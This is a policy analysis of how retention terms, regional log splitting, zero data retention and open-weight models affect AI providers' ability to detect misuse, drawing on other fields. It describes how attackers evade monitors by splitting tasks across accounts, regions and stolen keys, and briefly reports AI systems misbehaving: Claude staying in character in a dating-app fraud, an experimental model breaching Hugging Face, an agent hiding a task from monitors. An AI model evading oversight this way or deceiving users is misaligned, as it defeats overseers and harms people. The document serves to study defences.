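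The 30-day retention that Anthropic introduced in June 2026 for its most capable models also applies when those models run in other companies' clouds. By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the retained conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. Anthropic states that data retained through Amazon Bedrock stay in Amazon's cloud and that data retained through Google's service stay in Google's.

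AWS described the arrangement differently in June. Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* quotes AWS's warning that once customers opt in, "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". AWS's *Data retention* lists only one setting, "provider_data_share", under which customers can use Claude Fable 5. Anthropic and AWS may have changed the arrangement after the launch, or the stored copy may stay on Amazon's servers while Anthropic has access to it. In the second case, European customers would still have to deal with the GDPR's transfer rules.

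Customers who reject these terms lose access to the model. Under Bedrock's strictest setting, AWS stores no data, shares none with the developer, and blocks requests to any model that requires retention. Anthropic has since let some organisations use Claude Fable with zero data retention (ZDR), under a scheme where the customer holds the logs.

### Google's retention periods

Google's terms depend on the model and how the customer signed up. For most Gemini models, Google stores only prompts that its classifiers flag as suspicious, and only from customers who accepted its online terms. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default. Large organisations are presumably the most likely to have such an agreement, so Google may have the least visibility into its heaviest users.

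For Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), Google may log prompts and outputs for all customers and reduce them to "anonymized shingles". In computing, a shingle is usually a short run of consecutive words, and comparing shingles shows whether two texts are nearly the same. Google could use this comparison to detect someone sending 500 variations of one forbidden request, without anybody reading the prompts.

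Google also hosts models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It logs all traffic to the strongest of these models, and both Google and the developer run automated tools on the logs. OpenAI can therefore analyse how Google's customers use GPT-6 Astra, but it receives no data about Microsoft's customers. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon keeps only flagged traffic for most OpenAI models, stores it for up to 30 days, and analyses it automatically.

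Google does not encrypt any of its monitoring logs with customer-managed keys. A bank that holds the keys to its other data in Google's cloud therefore can't use them to block access to these logs.

Customers can also keep their own logs. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* describes a setting, off by default, that copies requests and responses into a database table the customer chooses. This helps a customer investigate its own users, but it presumably does not let Google see more, since Google does not list the setting among its monitoring measures.

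Google also keeps copies of processed Gemini prompts for up to 24 hours to speed up later answers. With a regional endpoint, the copies stored on disk stay in the chosen location, but with the global endpoint they can be in any region. If the model uses Google Maps, Google keeps the prompt and the answer for 30 days, and the customer cannot turn this off.

### Sovereign clouds and disconnected systems

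A sovereign cloud is a cloud service that a provider separates from its main network, usually with local staff, to limit foreign control. The separation doesn't necessarily stop abuse monitoring. Amazon's European documentation site, which appears to serve its European Sovereign Cloud, lists 30-day retention of all traffic for Claude Fable 5 and of flagged traffic for most OpenAI models. But companies often copy documentation between services, so this is weak evidence that the models run there on those terms.

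A disconnected system has no link to the internet, so the developer learns nothing unless somebody carries the records out. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes a Chinese military project that called for models from four Chinese developers to run on such a network. The operator of a disconnected system can run classifiers beside the model and keep full logs. But a developer that discovers a new jailbreak elsewhere can't check whether anyone has used it on the disconnected system, and improved safeguards don't take effect until the operator installs them.

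Developers need the operator's cooperation to monitor a deployed model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI while people are using it. Major commercial providers already use the underlying technology for fifteen of them, but Ansari judged none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state that operates the model itself.

### Downloaded open-weight models

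Developers of open-weight models publish the learned parameters for anyone to download. If a company runs such a model on its own computers, the prompts never leave its control. This meets a demand for data sovereignty more fully than any of the contracts above, but the developer receives no telemetry.

In a November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China found that American businesses widely use Chinese open-weight models and that much of this use is hard to track. Airbnb, for example, runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Both companies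 told the committees that they had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and had paid them nothing. According to IANS, the committees accepted that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China.

The committees offered these companies as illustrations, which do not show what share of American AI use runs on Chinese models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) quotes the committees' report as saying that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models. Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) attributes the same figure to Hugging Face, which runs such a site. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because one copy may serve millions of requests and another may never run. Chinese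 models also rank high by actual traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, where seven of the ten most-used models in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report cited in Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*.

Developers also lose track of models that other people have modified. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the original. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees want an "AI bill of materials". This list would show buyers which model is inside a product, but it would not show Moonshot how people use its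 model.

Even when a developer does not monitor its model, another company may. Airbnb can log its assistant's conversations, and a company that hosts an open-weight model for others can monitor its customers. But if a criminal runs the model on a private machine, nobody else sees the traffic, and the criminal can also remove the safeguards. The House report cites a test in which modifications costing an estimated $4,400 cut the refusal rate of a model by the Chinese developer Zhipu from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. Zhipu could not respond by closing an account, because downloading a model does not require one.

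The committees also cite public reports that an attacker used a Chinese security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model to breach several large South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026. If the attacker ran the model privately, DeepSeek had no logs to search.

The same freedom can help defenders. After an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models. Hall reports that those models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

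### Limits from law, contracts and preferences

One way to tell a legal limit from the others is to ask whether the developer could see the logs if the customer agreed. In Russia, the customer's agreement would not be enough, because the regulator can forbid data exports. The US bulk data rule would restrict reviewers in China even if an American customer approved of them. EU law is less strict. While the Data Privacy Framework remains in force, a European company can use OpenAI's default API, which keeps logs for 30 days, if it meets the GDPR's other requirements.

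Most of the limits on the major American providers therefore come from contracts. EU law does not require OpenAI to combine European storage with reduced logging, and Microsoft stores logs in Europe without reducing logging. Microsoft's refusal to share prompts with OpenAI and Google's exemption for customers with master agreements are also contractual terms.

Customers choose among these contracts according to their own preferences. They can apply for ZDR, pay more for a specific region or download an open-weight model. Many American companies download open-weight models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. The law still influences some choices. For example, a hospital may ask for ZDR because it fears a dispute with its regulator, even if the regulator would have accepted 30-day logs.

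Disconnected government systems combine all three kinds of limit. Secrecy laws may forbid officials to release the records, the supplier agrees in its contract to go without them, and the government would probably want to withhold them anyway. Developers of open-weight models give up the ability to see how a model is later used when they publish its parameters, even if no law or contract restricts monitoring.

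## Does splitting logs by region make misuse harder to detect?

Splitting logs by region makes misuse harder to detect if an attacker works in several regions at once and nobody can combine the evidence. It matters much less if the attacker stays in one region, because the reviewers there still have the whole record. Deleting logs can hide even an attacker who uses a single account, because under zero data retention (ZDR) the provider has no earlier prompts to compare in any region.

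### Misuse that one request does not reveal

OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that some misuse becomes visible only when a system looks at many requests together. The kinds they cite require different amounts of linking:

- Within one account, a monitor can notice someone who keeps probing the safeguards, as in best-of-N jailbreaking, or an AI agent that carries on after its user has told it to stop.
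- Across one person's separate conversations, it can notice a harmful project that the person has cut into routine-looking tasks, such as an espionage or data extortion campaign.
- Across accounts, it can notice a coordinated group, or a thief using other customers' credentials.

Regional splitting mainly affects the search across accounts, since one account's requests will usually sit in one archive.

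A fraud described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) supports the argument well. A studio based in China ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 of the supposed singles and talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange showed that the studio was deceiving its customers and charging them for it. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised harm to the user in its reasoning but stayed in character.

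*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tests the argument with simulated attacks. It divides a harmful hacking task among several user accounts and hides the pieces in a large volume of ordinary coding conversations. In these tests, the attack evaded monitors that examine one conversation at a time, but a monitor that looked up related activity in other accounts whenever a new request arrived found it in real time.

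In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) add up evidence for each user ID across conversations. They point out that an attacker remembers what earlier conversations produced, while an AI agent starts each one afresh. Their method therefore tracks which capabilities a user has gained over time. It would presumably lose track of an attacker who changed accounts between sessions.

A provider could pool its logs from every region and still miss much of the misuse in them. The monitor in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) looked for clusters of harmful requests across conversations. This reduced misuse, but attackers who split their task into pieces could still often get past it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) cites an experiment in which an agent spread a hidden task over several proposed code changes. Monitors that were simply given more of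 the history missed it, and only one that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught it.

### How developers linked accounts in published cases

Some of the best-documented cases of misuse involve distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation is a normal technique, but Anthropic forbids competitors to distill Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping this, so its description of the harm calls for some caution, but its account of the detection is unusually specific.

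A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning, which is harmless by itself. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their traffic. In other cases, Anthropic relied on IP addresses and request metadata (data about a request other than its text), and sometimes on confirmation from other companies. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation.

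These signals crossed borders because Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the developers used proxy services, which resell access through accounts that appear to be in other countries. In a later operation, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. That is about 55 requests per account, which an ordinary programmer could easily send. Anthropic's own service stores customers' data in the United States, so its investigators did not have to combine separate logs from Singapore and Japan. If the logs had been split, each set would have shown only part of the network, although a campaign this large might have stood out even in half the records.

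In a May 2026 case, Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. An investigation led to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform routed its traffic through the United States and used a zero data retention (ZDR) service to conceal the content.

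A check on a single request started the investigation, but Anthropic pursued it only after reviewing the application's content and its link to a military research institute. The platform's developers had also used Claude through resellers and fake accounts outside the zero-data-retention (ZDR) service, and Anthropic seems to have learned much of what it did about their aims from that use. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator regained access within days, and the scientists continued to reach Claude through companies with ZDR. A regional archive would probably have labeled the traffic American because it entered through American infrastructure.

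Other operations run from one place. One person in Bangladesh's Gaibandha District rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news in Bengali. OpenAI banned a coordinated network of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Cambodia, and likely operated in or around Poipet, a city that public reporting has repeatedly linked to scam compounds. If each operation's logs had been kept in one regional archive, investigators in that region could have studied the operation without records from elsewhere.

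Investigators also use evidence from outside their logs. Anthropic's inquiry into a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic began with a tip from a research group, and its Kenyan case began with one from OpenAI. OpenAI compared public posts on X to see whether two influence operations with Chinese origins were connected. Accounts from both had posted the same images of the Philippine president, but OpenAI concluded that this wasn't enough to prove a link.

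OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers seldom keep to one platform and may use different AI models at different stages. Each provider therefore holds only part of the evidence, even if it pools its logs from every region. Describing cases from early 2025, Anthropic says techniques for summarising large volumes of conversations helped it detect misuse, but these could cover only the conversations it held.

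### A worked example with five regions

A calculation shows how much harder splitting logs by region can make it to detect misuse. Suppose a provider counts suspicious-looking events that share a feature, such as the same payment card. Innocent customers produce an average of 2 such events a week in each of five regions. A misuse campaign adds an average of 4 a week in each region, or 20 in total.

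If events occur at random and independently, the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of this kind. When the average is $\lambda$, the chance of at least $k$ events is

$$P(X \ge k) = 1 - \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^j}{j!}$$

A provider that pools its logs expects 10 events in a normal week and 30 during the campaign. If its alarm goes off at 22 events, it has a 94.6% chance of catching the campaign and a 0.07% chance of a false alarm in a normal week.

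With separate logs, each region expects 2 events normally and 6 during the campaign. If each alarm goes off at 10, one region catches the campaign with probability 0.084. The chance that at least one of the five does so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.084)^5 \approx 0.355$$

| Campaign | Alarm | Chance of catching it in a week | Chance of a false alarm in a normal week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 extra events in each region | Pooled, at 22 | 94.6% | 0.07% |
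| 4 extra events in each region | Separate, at 10 | 35.5% | 0.02% |
| 20 extra events in one region | Pooled, at 22 | 94.6% | 0.07% |
| 20 extra events in one region | Separate, at 10 | 99.8% | 0.02% |

The separate alarms are slightly stricter than the pooled one, which explains part of the gap. Lowering their thresholds to 9 raises the chance of catching the dispersed campaign to 56%, but it also raises the false alarm rate to 0.12%, above the pooled rate. Most of the gap remains because pooling five regions multiplies the number of campaign events by five but multiplies the random variation in innocent events by only about 2.2 (the square root of five).

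When all 20 extra events fall in one region, the expected count there is 22, and the regional alarm almost always goes off. It detects the campaign slightly more often than the pooled alarm because it excludes harmless events from other regions. A provider worried about both concentrated and dispersed attacks would want regional alarms and a pooled one.

Regions do not need to share prompts for the pooled alarm to work. If each region reports only its weekly count, the provider can add the five counts and recover the full 94.6%. Methods such as secure aggregation could hide each region's count and reveal only the total.

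This works only if the regions can tell which events belong together. Without the shared payment card, each region would have to count every suspicious event from every customer. Suppose that came to 200 a week per region, or 1,000 in total. The total would vary by about 32 from week to week by chance alone, which is more than the campaign's 20 events, so an alarm with the same false-alarm rate as the pooled one above would catch the campaign less than 1% of the time. The regions therefore have to share something that identifies the actor, such as a card number or a coded version of it, and European regulators would probably treat that as personal data.

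Real attackers who know that the alarms are regional can also use proxy accounts to spread their work cheaply across regions. Attackers who use stolen API keys can spread it without planning to. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and media using API keys found exposed online, and rotated among the keys so that the traffic blended in with that of their owners. If the owners of such keys have chosen different regions and retention terms, the attacker's requests end up in different archives, and some are not archived at all.

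Current contracts somewhat limit how much split logs help attackers. Thousands of throwaway accounts would normally fall under OpenAI's default logging, because OpenAI must approve regional storage outside the United States. Attackers are more likely to benefit by going through an approved customer, either by stealing its keys or using a service it resells.

### What regional splitting leaves in place

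Real-time classifiers run before anyone stores a log, so they work in every region where the provider installs them. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tested one that reads a model's internal activity while the model works. The researchers replayed attacks that had beaten the model's other safeguards, covering 88 kinds of harmful behaviour. Adding the monitor cut the number of behaviours for which at least one successful attack went unflagged from 77 to 16, although a patient attacker would look for one of those 16. The monitor also rarely interrupted legitimate coding.

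Attackers have changed their plans because of such checks. Anthropic reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu tried to collect Claude Fable's answers to cybersecurity problems and gave up after the model's safeguards degraded the results. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because they judged those models' safeguards weaker.

Metadata often still leaves the region too. The payment methods, IP addresses and timing that exposed the distillation networks are not prompt text, and OpenAI's regional storage terms let it process account and usage data anywhere. A provider could therefore lose access to the prompts but keep much of the data that links accounts. It can see from metadata that 200 accounts share a payment card, but it may need to read some prompts to learn whether the accounts belong to a fraud ring or a large employer. Strict localization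 laws cover more than these contracts do, because a name or an IP address tied to an account is usually personal data too.

Local reviewers may also recognise things that a distant team would miss. In one Chinese surveillance operation, the reports on religious leaders had a heading for 抓手 (*zhuāshǒu*), literally a "grab handle", which Anthropic identifies as an official term for leverage over a person. Someone working from a rough translation could easily overlook it. But a central team can hire people who know the language and the politics, and a regional team might lack speakers of the language that an attacker in its region uses.

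A central log archive is a target for thieves. Prompts can contain secrets that users never meant to store with an AI company. When DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, one set contained working credentials for a Russian government database. A break-in at one supplier can also expose many organisations. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group broke into a software provider and extracted the data of roughly 200 of its customers. Neither case involved the theft of an AI developer's logs, but both suggest what such a theft could expose. Regional archives would limit the loss from one break-in, unless the same stolen password opened all of them, but they would also give the provider more systems to defend.

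### Missing detection rates

No provider appears to have published detection rates by region or by retention setting. The most useful figure would be the share of misuse a monitor catches at a chosen rate of false alarms, which *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* treats as a key measure. Providers mostly publish case studies and totals instead. For July to December 2025, Anthropic reported about 52,000 appeals against account bans, of which it upheld about 1,700, and 5,005 pieces of content sent to the US clearinghouse for child abuse reports. These totals leave out any misuse the provider failed to notice.

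The case studies have the same gap, because a provider can describe only the misuse it found. They also provide little evidence about mandatory retention for the Mythos class, Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic extended that requirement to Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Apart from one distillation case, all the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved models outside the Mythos class. The stronger safeguards on Mythos-class models may have kept attackers away, or some misuse of those models may have gone undetected.

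Anthropic is well placed to measure how stored logs affect misuse detection, because some customers are allowed to use Fable with zero data retention (ZDR), so the same model has run both with and without them. The company could plant test attacks under each arrangement, some confined to one account and some spread over many, and publish how many its monitors caught. OpenAI could run the same test across its regions. For now, the only measured effects come from computer security, finance and child protection, where investigators lost access to monitoring data earlier.

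## What happened in other fields when rules restricted monitoring data?

Investigators in other fields have mostly found less, or worked more slowly, after rules cut them off from monitoring data. The main exception is drug safety, where US regulators monitor medicines without collecting patients' records in one place. The difference seems to depend largely on whether one database holds all the evidence about a case. A patient's prescription and later hospital stay are usually recorded in the same database, whereas money launderers deliberately spread transfers over many banks.

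### Defensive tasks that localization would block

Companies defend their networks with telemetry much like an AI developer's, such as records of who logged in, from where, and what the account did next. In *The Effects of Data Localization on Cybersecurity*, Swire and Kennedy-Mayo (2022) found that barring personal data from leaving a country would affect 13 of the 14 groups of security controls in ISO 27002, an international standard. The exception was physical security. The count is weaker evidence than it sounds because it includes trivial effects as well as large ones. It also seems to include cryptography, although they accept that encryption itself may not require any data transfers.

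Their most useful argument is that the effect depends on how many countries have such laws. If only the EU banned exports, a global company could gather all its logs in Europe and run its security team there. If India did the same, no single place could hold both sets of logs. An AI developer might therefore only have to move its monitoring team after the first strict law, but would have to split it after the second. The analysis assumes a complete ban on transfers, however, and few laws are this strict. Russia, for example, lets companies send copies abroad after notifying the regulator.

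A second study approaches the problem from the attacker's side. Swire, Kennedy-Mayo and colleagues (2023), in *Risks to Cybersecurity from Data Localization, Organized by Techniques, Tactics, and Procedures*, used a standard catalogue of 14 attacker tactics and judged that losing personal data would hinder the defence against 13 of them. They examined three defensive tasks in detail:

- Threat hunting means searching for intruders who have already got past the defences. It relies on usernames, file names and IP addresses, and a small regional dataset gives a poorer picture of normal behaviour.
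- Defenders also trace intruders who move from one account to another. They look for logins at odd hours, or one account on several machines at once, which is difficult if some of the machines are in a country whose logs they cannot read.
- In red teaming, a company hires people to attack its own systems. These testers have to obey export rules that real attackers ignore.

The first two tasks have close equivalents in AI monitoring, where a provider looks for misuse that its classifiers missed and for stolen credentials. Red teaming is less comparable, because a developer can attack its own model with invented prompts and doesn't need user data.

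Swire and colleagues also model how long an attack would go unnoticed. An attacker tries 60 addresses an hour from a list of 100 million, and a security company protects 100,000 of them. The company detects the attack when it first reaches a protected address. With $N$ addresses, $K$ of them protected, the chance of detection after $n$ tries is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{N-n}{K}}{\binom{N}{K}} \approx 1 - e^{-nK/N}$$

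This reaches 80% after 27 hours. If localization splits the protected addresses into two equal groups, each group takes twice as long to reach 80%, about 54 hours (the paper gives 55).

But the split does not reduce the total number of protected addresses, so there is still an 80% chance that one of the two groups will detect the attack within 27 hours. The delay arises only if that group cannot warn the other. A warning can describe the flaw under attack without including personal data, although the attacker's IP address might count as personal data in Europe. Similarly, an AI provider's European team could tell its American colleagues how a new jailbreak works without sending them anyone's chats.

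Neither study measured actual breaches. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo say they identify the direction of effects but not their size. Microsoft helped fund both studies, and three of the second study's six authors work for CrowdStrike, a company that sells cross-border security monitoring. The studies are a good guide to which tasks a strict law would obstruct, but not to how many more attacks would succeed.

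### Domain owners hidden under the GDPR

Until May 2018, anyone could look up the owner of an internet domain in a public directory called WHOIS, which usually listed their name, email address, telephone number and postal address. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, then restricted access to most of this information to avoid conflict with the GDPR. Investigators must now ask the registrar that manages the domain for each hidden record.

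Criminals buy hundreds of domains and switch to new ones as defenders block the old. Investigators who found one had been able to search the directory for others with the same email address or telephone number. Even a false name helped if the criminal used it repeatedly. AI developers use account data in much the same way. Anthropic, for example, linked fraudulent accounts through shared payment methods.

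Weissinger, Piscitello and Wilson (2021), in *ICANN, GDPR, and the WHOIS*, collected 277 replies from security staff, lawyers, police and others who use the WHOIS directory. Two-thirds said they had become less able to detect malicious domains, and 94% said the change made it harder to investigate links between domains and the people behind them. Responding to a threat now took unacceptably long, according to 71%. Answers were more mixed about detecting malicious activity of all kinds, with 41% reporting a decline and 25% an improvement, presumably because investigators have other tools that keep improving.

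Requests for hidden records have been a poor substitute for open access. M3AAWG (2018), an industry group that fights online abuse, wrote that the requests added days to work that had often taken hours or one day. By 2021, 61% of requests took more than a week, up from 36% in 2018. Weissinger and colleagues also cite a company that sent more than 4,500 requests over six months and received the owner's details for 10% of them. Phishing campaigns do most of their damage in the first hours or days, so even a truthful answer often comes too late.

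The survey records opinions, and the investigators who replied were probably the more frustrated ones. About one in ten of the estimated 2,500 to 4,000 people reached through mailing lists replied, and the groups that ran the survey were pressing ICANN for better access. Most respondents who could judge the amount of abuse thought it had grown, but Weissinger and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the new rule was responsible. ICANN's chief executive, Marby (2021), replied that the rule had preserved as much of the directory as possible. Weissinger and colleagues object that the rule allowed companies to hide more than the GDPR requires, including details of businesses and of people outside the EU.

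The companies that register domains kept their access to the data, so the case has little bearing on an AI provider searching its own logs. It is more relevant to an outsider who needs someone else's records, such as an OpenAI investigator asking whether Anthropic has banned the same payment card, or a central safety team that has to request each log from a separate regional operator. If an answer takes a week, an attacker can send 500 variations of a forbidden prompt and abandon the account before the answer arrives.

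### Message scanning in the EU

Child protection provides the closest thing to an experiment. Many platforms compare the images their users send with digital fingerprints of known abuse images and report any matches. On 21 December 2020, the EU's ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications, began to cover messaging services. Facebook, the source of most reports, stopped scanning messages in the EU. Google and Microsoft kept scanning despite the legal uncertainty. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports, received 58% fewer reports concerning the EU over the next 18 weeks.

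The fall was so sudden that the halt in scanning is by far the most likely cause. It is harder to know how much protection children lost, because many reports concern the same material. Facebook found that copies of six videos made up more than half of the content it reported in October and November 2020. Losing another report of a familiar video matters less than losing the first report of a new victim, but both reduce the total by one.

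In 2021 the EU introduced a temporary exemption that allowed voluntary scanning again, and it later extended this to April 2026. Talks between Parliament and the member states on another extension broke down in March, according to an official chronology on EUR-Lex (2026). The European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026) reports that Parliament then rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228 and that the exemption lapsed after 3 April. Two weeks before that vote, Parliament had backed a shorter extension that would have excluded end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read, and stopped platforms from scanning traffic data alongside content.

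Parliament had also wanted judicial review of scanning but dropped that condition in the summer, according to Telecompaper's *European Parliament wants encrypted comms excluded in new ePrivacy derogation proposal*. On 23 July the EU allowed scanning again, still with an exception for encrypted services, CP24's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026) reports. The new exemption runs until 8 April 2028, according to Telecompaper's *EU reinstates ePrivacy derogation to allow online checks for child sexual abuse*. CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* (2026) reports that the exemption also covers grooming, in which an adult gradually wins a child's trust to abuse them.

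The gap lasted nearly sixteen weeks, about as long as the period of the 58% fall. Its effect on reports would have depended on whether each company stopped scanning, as Facebook had in 2020, or continued at its own legal risk.

Fingerprint matching examines one image at a time, so the 2020 case is comparable to an AI provider switching off its real-time classifiers. Regional storage and zero data retention (ZDR) do not normally require that, so the 58% fall would be a poor estimate of their effect. Grooming more closely resembles the kind of misuse that providers need stored logs to detect, because a single message may look innocent.

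The ePrivacy rules concern messages between people, so they would presumably not apply to an ordinary conversation with a chatbot. The case is still relevant to AI because so much depended on a single company. Facebook and Google responded differently to the same law, and because Facebook sent most of the reports, its caution determined most of the outcome. Similarly, a few providers handle a large share of AI use, so monitoring could fall considerably if just one of them interpreted an unclear rule strictly.

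### Money laundering across banks and borders

Banks generally look for money laundering in their own customers' transactions, so they see only part of a scheme that passes through several banks. In *Project Aurora* (2023), the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, tested how much a wider view would help.

The project simulated two months of payments between 155,250 people and businesses using 29 financial institutions in six countries. It then added two kinds of laundering: layering, which passes money through a chain of accounts to hide its origin, and smurfing, which breaks a large sum into payments too small to trigger a report. The project used several machine-learning models and a conventional set of fixed rules to look for the launderers in data from one institution, one country or all six.

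With one institution's data, the fixed rules detected at most 25% of the launderers. The best model, which analyses the network of payments, detected about 80% with data from all six countries. BIS repeated the tests with privacy protections, which lowered that figure to about 75%. BIS had hoped to encrypt all the data in a form that still allows computation, but the encrypted files were too large to process, so it instead encrypted the account identifiers and added random noise to the transactions.

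| What the banks share | Method | Launderers caught | False alarms, if fixed rules at single banks produce 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Fixed rules | Up to 25% | 100 |
| Protected records, within each country | Machine learning | About 60% | Not much above 20 |
| Protected records within each country, and model updates between countries | Machine learning | About 70% | Under 25 |
| Protected records, across all six countries | Machine learning | About 75% | 20 |
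| Model updates only | Machine learning | Slightly under 70% | 60 |

BIS emphasises that the cross-border system caught three times as many launderers as current practice. That figure compares fixed rules at one bank with machine learning across six countries, so it reflects a change in method as well as data. When machine learning was used in both cases, expanding the data from one country to six raised detection from about 60% to 75%. This gain is useful but much smaller than the one in the previous section's five-region calculation.

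In the tests without privacy protections, machine learning at single banks produced about 60 false alarms for every 100 from the fixed rules. Pooling records within each country cut that to about 25, and adding other countries' records reduced it only slightly further. This suggests that an AI provider might get much of the benefit of a global archive by combining accounts within a region, at least for limiting reviewers' workload.

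In the last row of the table, the banks used federated learning to train a detector together without sharing any records. It caught more launderers than the separate national pools did, but it produced about three times as many false alarms as the cross-border pool. Each bank could apply it only to its own transactions, so a bank might recognise a suspicious account and still be unable to see where the money went next. Similarly, AI providers could share a misuse classifier between regions and still miss that accounts in Frankfurt and Tokyo were being used for the same project.

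The test's design favoured monitoring with a wide view of the data. BIS chose complex laundering schemes because they were ideal for demonstrating the project's aims. Every institution used the same data format with no missing fields, the models learned from correctly labelled examples, and the launderers never changed their methods. BIS considers trials with real data crucial.

Payments are also easier to connect than prompts. Each transfer identifies both the sender and the recipient, so an analyst can follow it from one bank's records to another's. When two AI accounts split a harmful task, the log of one may not identify the other. Pooling AI logs would therefore probably help less than pooling payment records did, unless the logs also contained shared identifiers such as card numbers.

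### Drug safety without a central database

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to watch for harm from medicines it has already approved. The painkiller Vioxx left the market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Three years later, Congress told the agency to build a system that could use the records of 100 million people by 2012. The FDA started a pilot in 2009 and launched the full system, called Sentinel, in 2016. The FDA sends questions to health insurers and hospital groups, which keep their patients' records themselves.

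A typical question is whether people who start taking one drug bleed more often than people who start another. The FDA defines who counts as a new user and which diagnoses count as bleeding. A coordinating centre, led by the Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute, turns those definitions into a program. Each insurer runs the program on its own computers, checks the output and returns only summary results, such as the number of patients and bleeds in each group. The centre then combines them.

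One program can run everywhere because each participant copies its data into its own tables, which have the same layout everywhere, known as the common data model. Prescriptions, diagnoses and procedures have the same column names and codes at every insurer. Another table records when each person was insured. Without it, an analyst could not tell a patient who had no bleed from one who had changed insurers. The coordinating centre checks each new copy of the data for errors, such as an implausible drop in prescriptions.

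Sentinel also depends on institutions that remain in place between questions. The insurers have standing contracts and staff who know the data, and the centre keeps tested programs it can reuse. If the FDA had to negotiate access and agree on definitions for each question, an answer could take years.

After the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. In 2012 it used the system's pilot to compare new users of dabigatran with new users of warfarin, an older drug, and found that bleeding was about twice as common with warfarin. The FDA had probably received so many reports because doctors are more likely to report problems with a new drug. But the comparison did not fully account for differences in the patients' age and health. A larger FDA study in 2014 did, and it found less bleeding in the brain with dabigatran than with warfarin but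 more in the stomach and intestines.

Summary results are sometimes not enough. When the FDA studied a rare bowel obstruction after rotavirus vaccination, reviewers checked the medical records of suspected cases because a billing code could be wrong. The FDA's Sentinel system removes the need to read most records, but reviewers still have to read a few.

The method would suit AI malfunctions better than deliberate misuse. Suppose a provider suspects that its model understates serious findings in doctors' letters. The provider could send the same test to its archives in Europe, India and Japan, have local staff check a sample of the flagged chats, and collect only the error rates. Someone would first have to suspect the problem, perhaps from incident reports, as reports of bleeding prompted the dabigatran study.

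AI misuse is harder to detect than drug side effects because attackers, unlike patients, disguise what they are doing. Sentinel also usually cannot follow a patient from one insurer to another. This matters little if the prescription and the bleed occur under the same insurer, but an attacker with accounts in several regions would exploit that gap.

AI telemetry has no equivalent of a diagnosis code, so a provider would need to define events such as "the agent continued after the user told it to stop". A provider that writes the logging software for all its regions could make the tables match from the start, but competing providers would first have to agree on the definitions.

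## How are AI incidents reported and investigated across borders?

Developers report serious AI incidents separately to each government that requires it, and no outside body has to compare the reports. The laws differ on what counts as an incident and how soon a report is due. They also leave most of the investigation to the company involved, so what a regulator learns depends largely on which logs that company kept.

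### Who must report what

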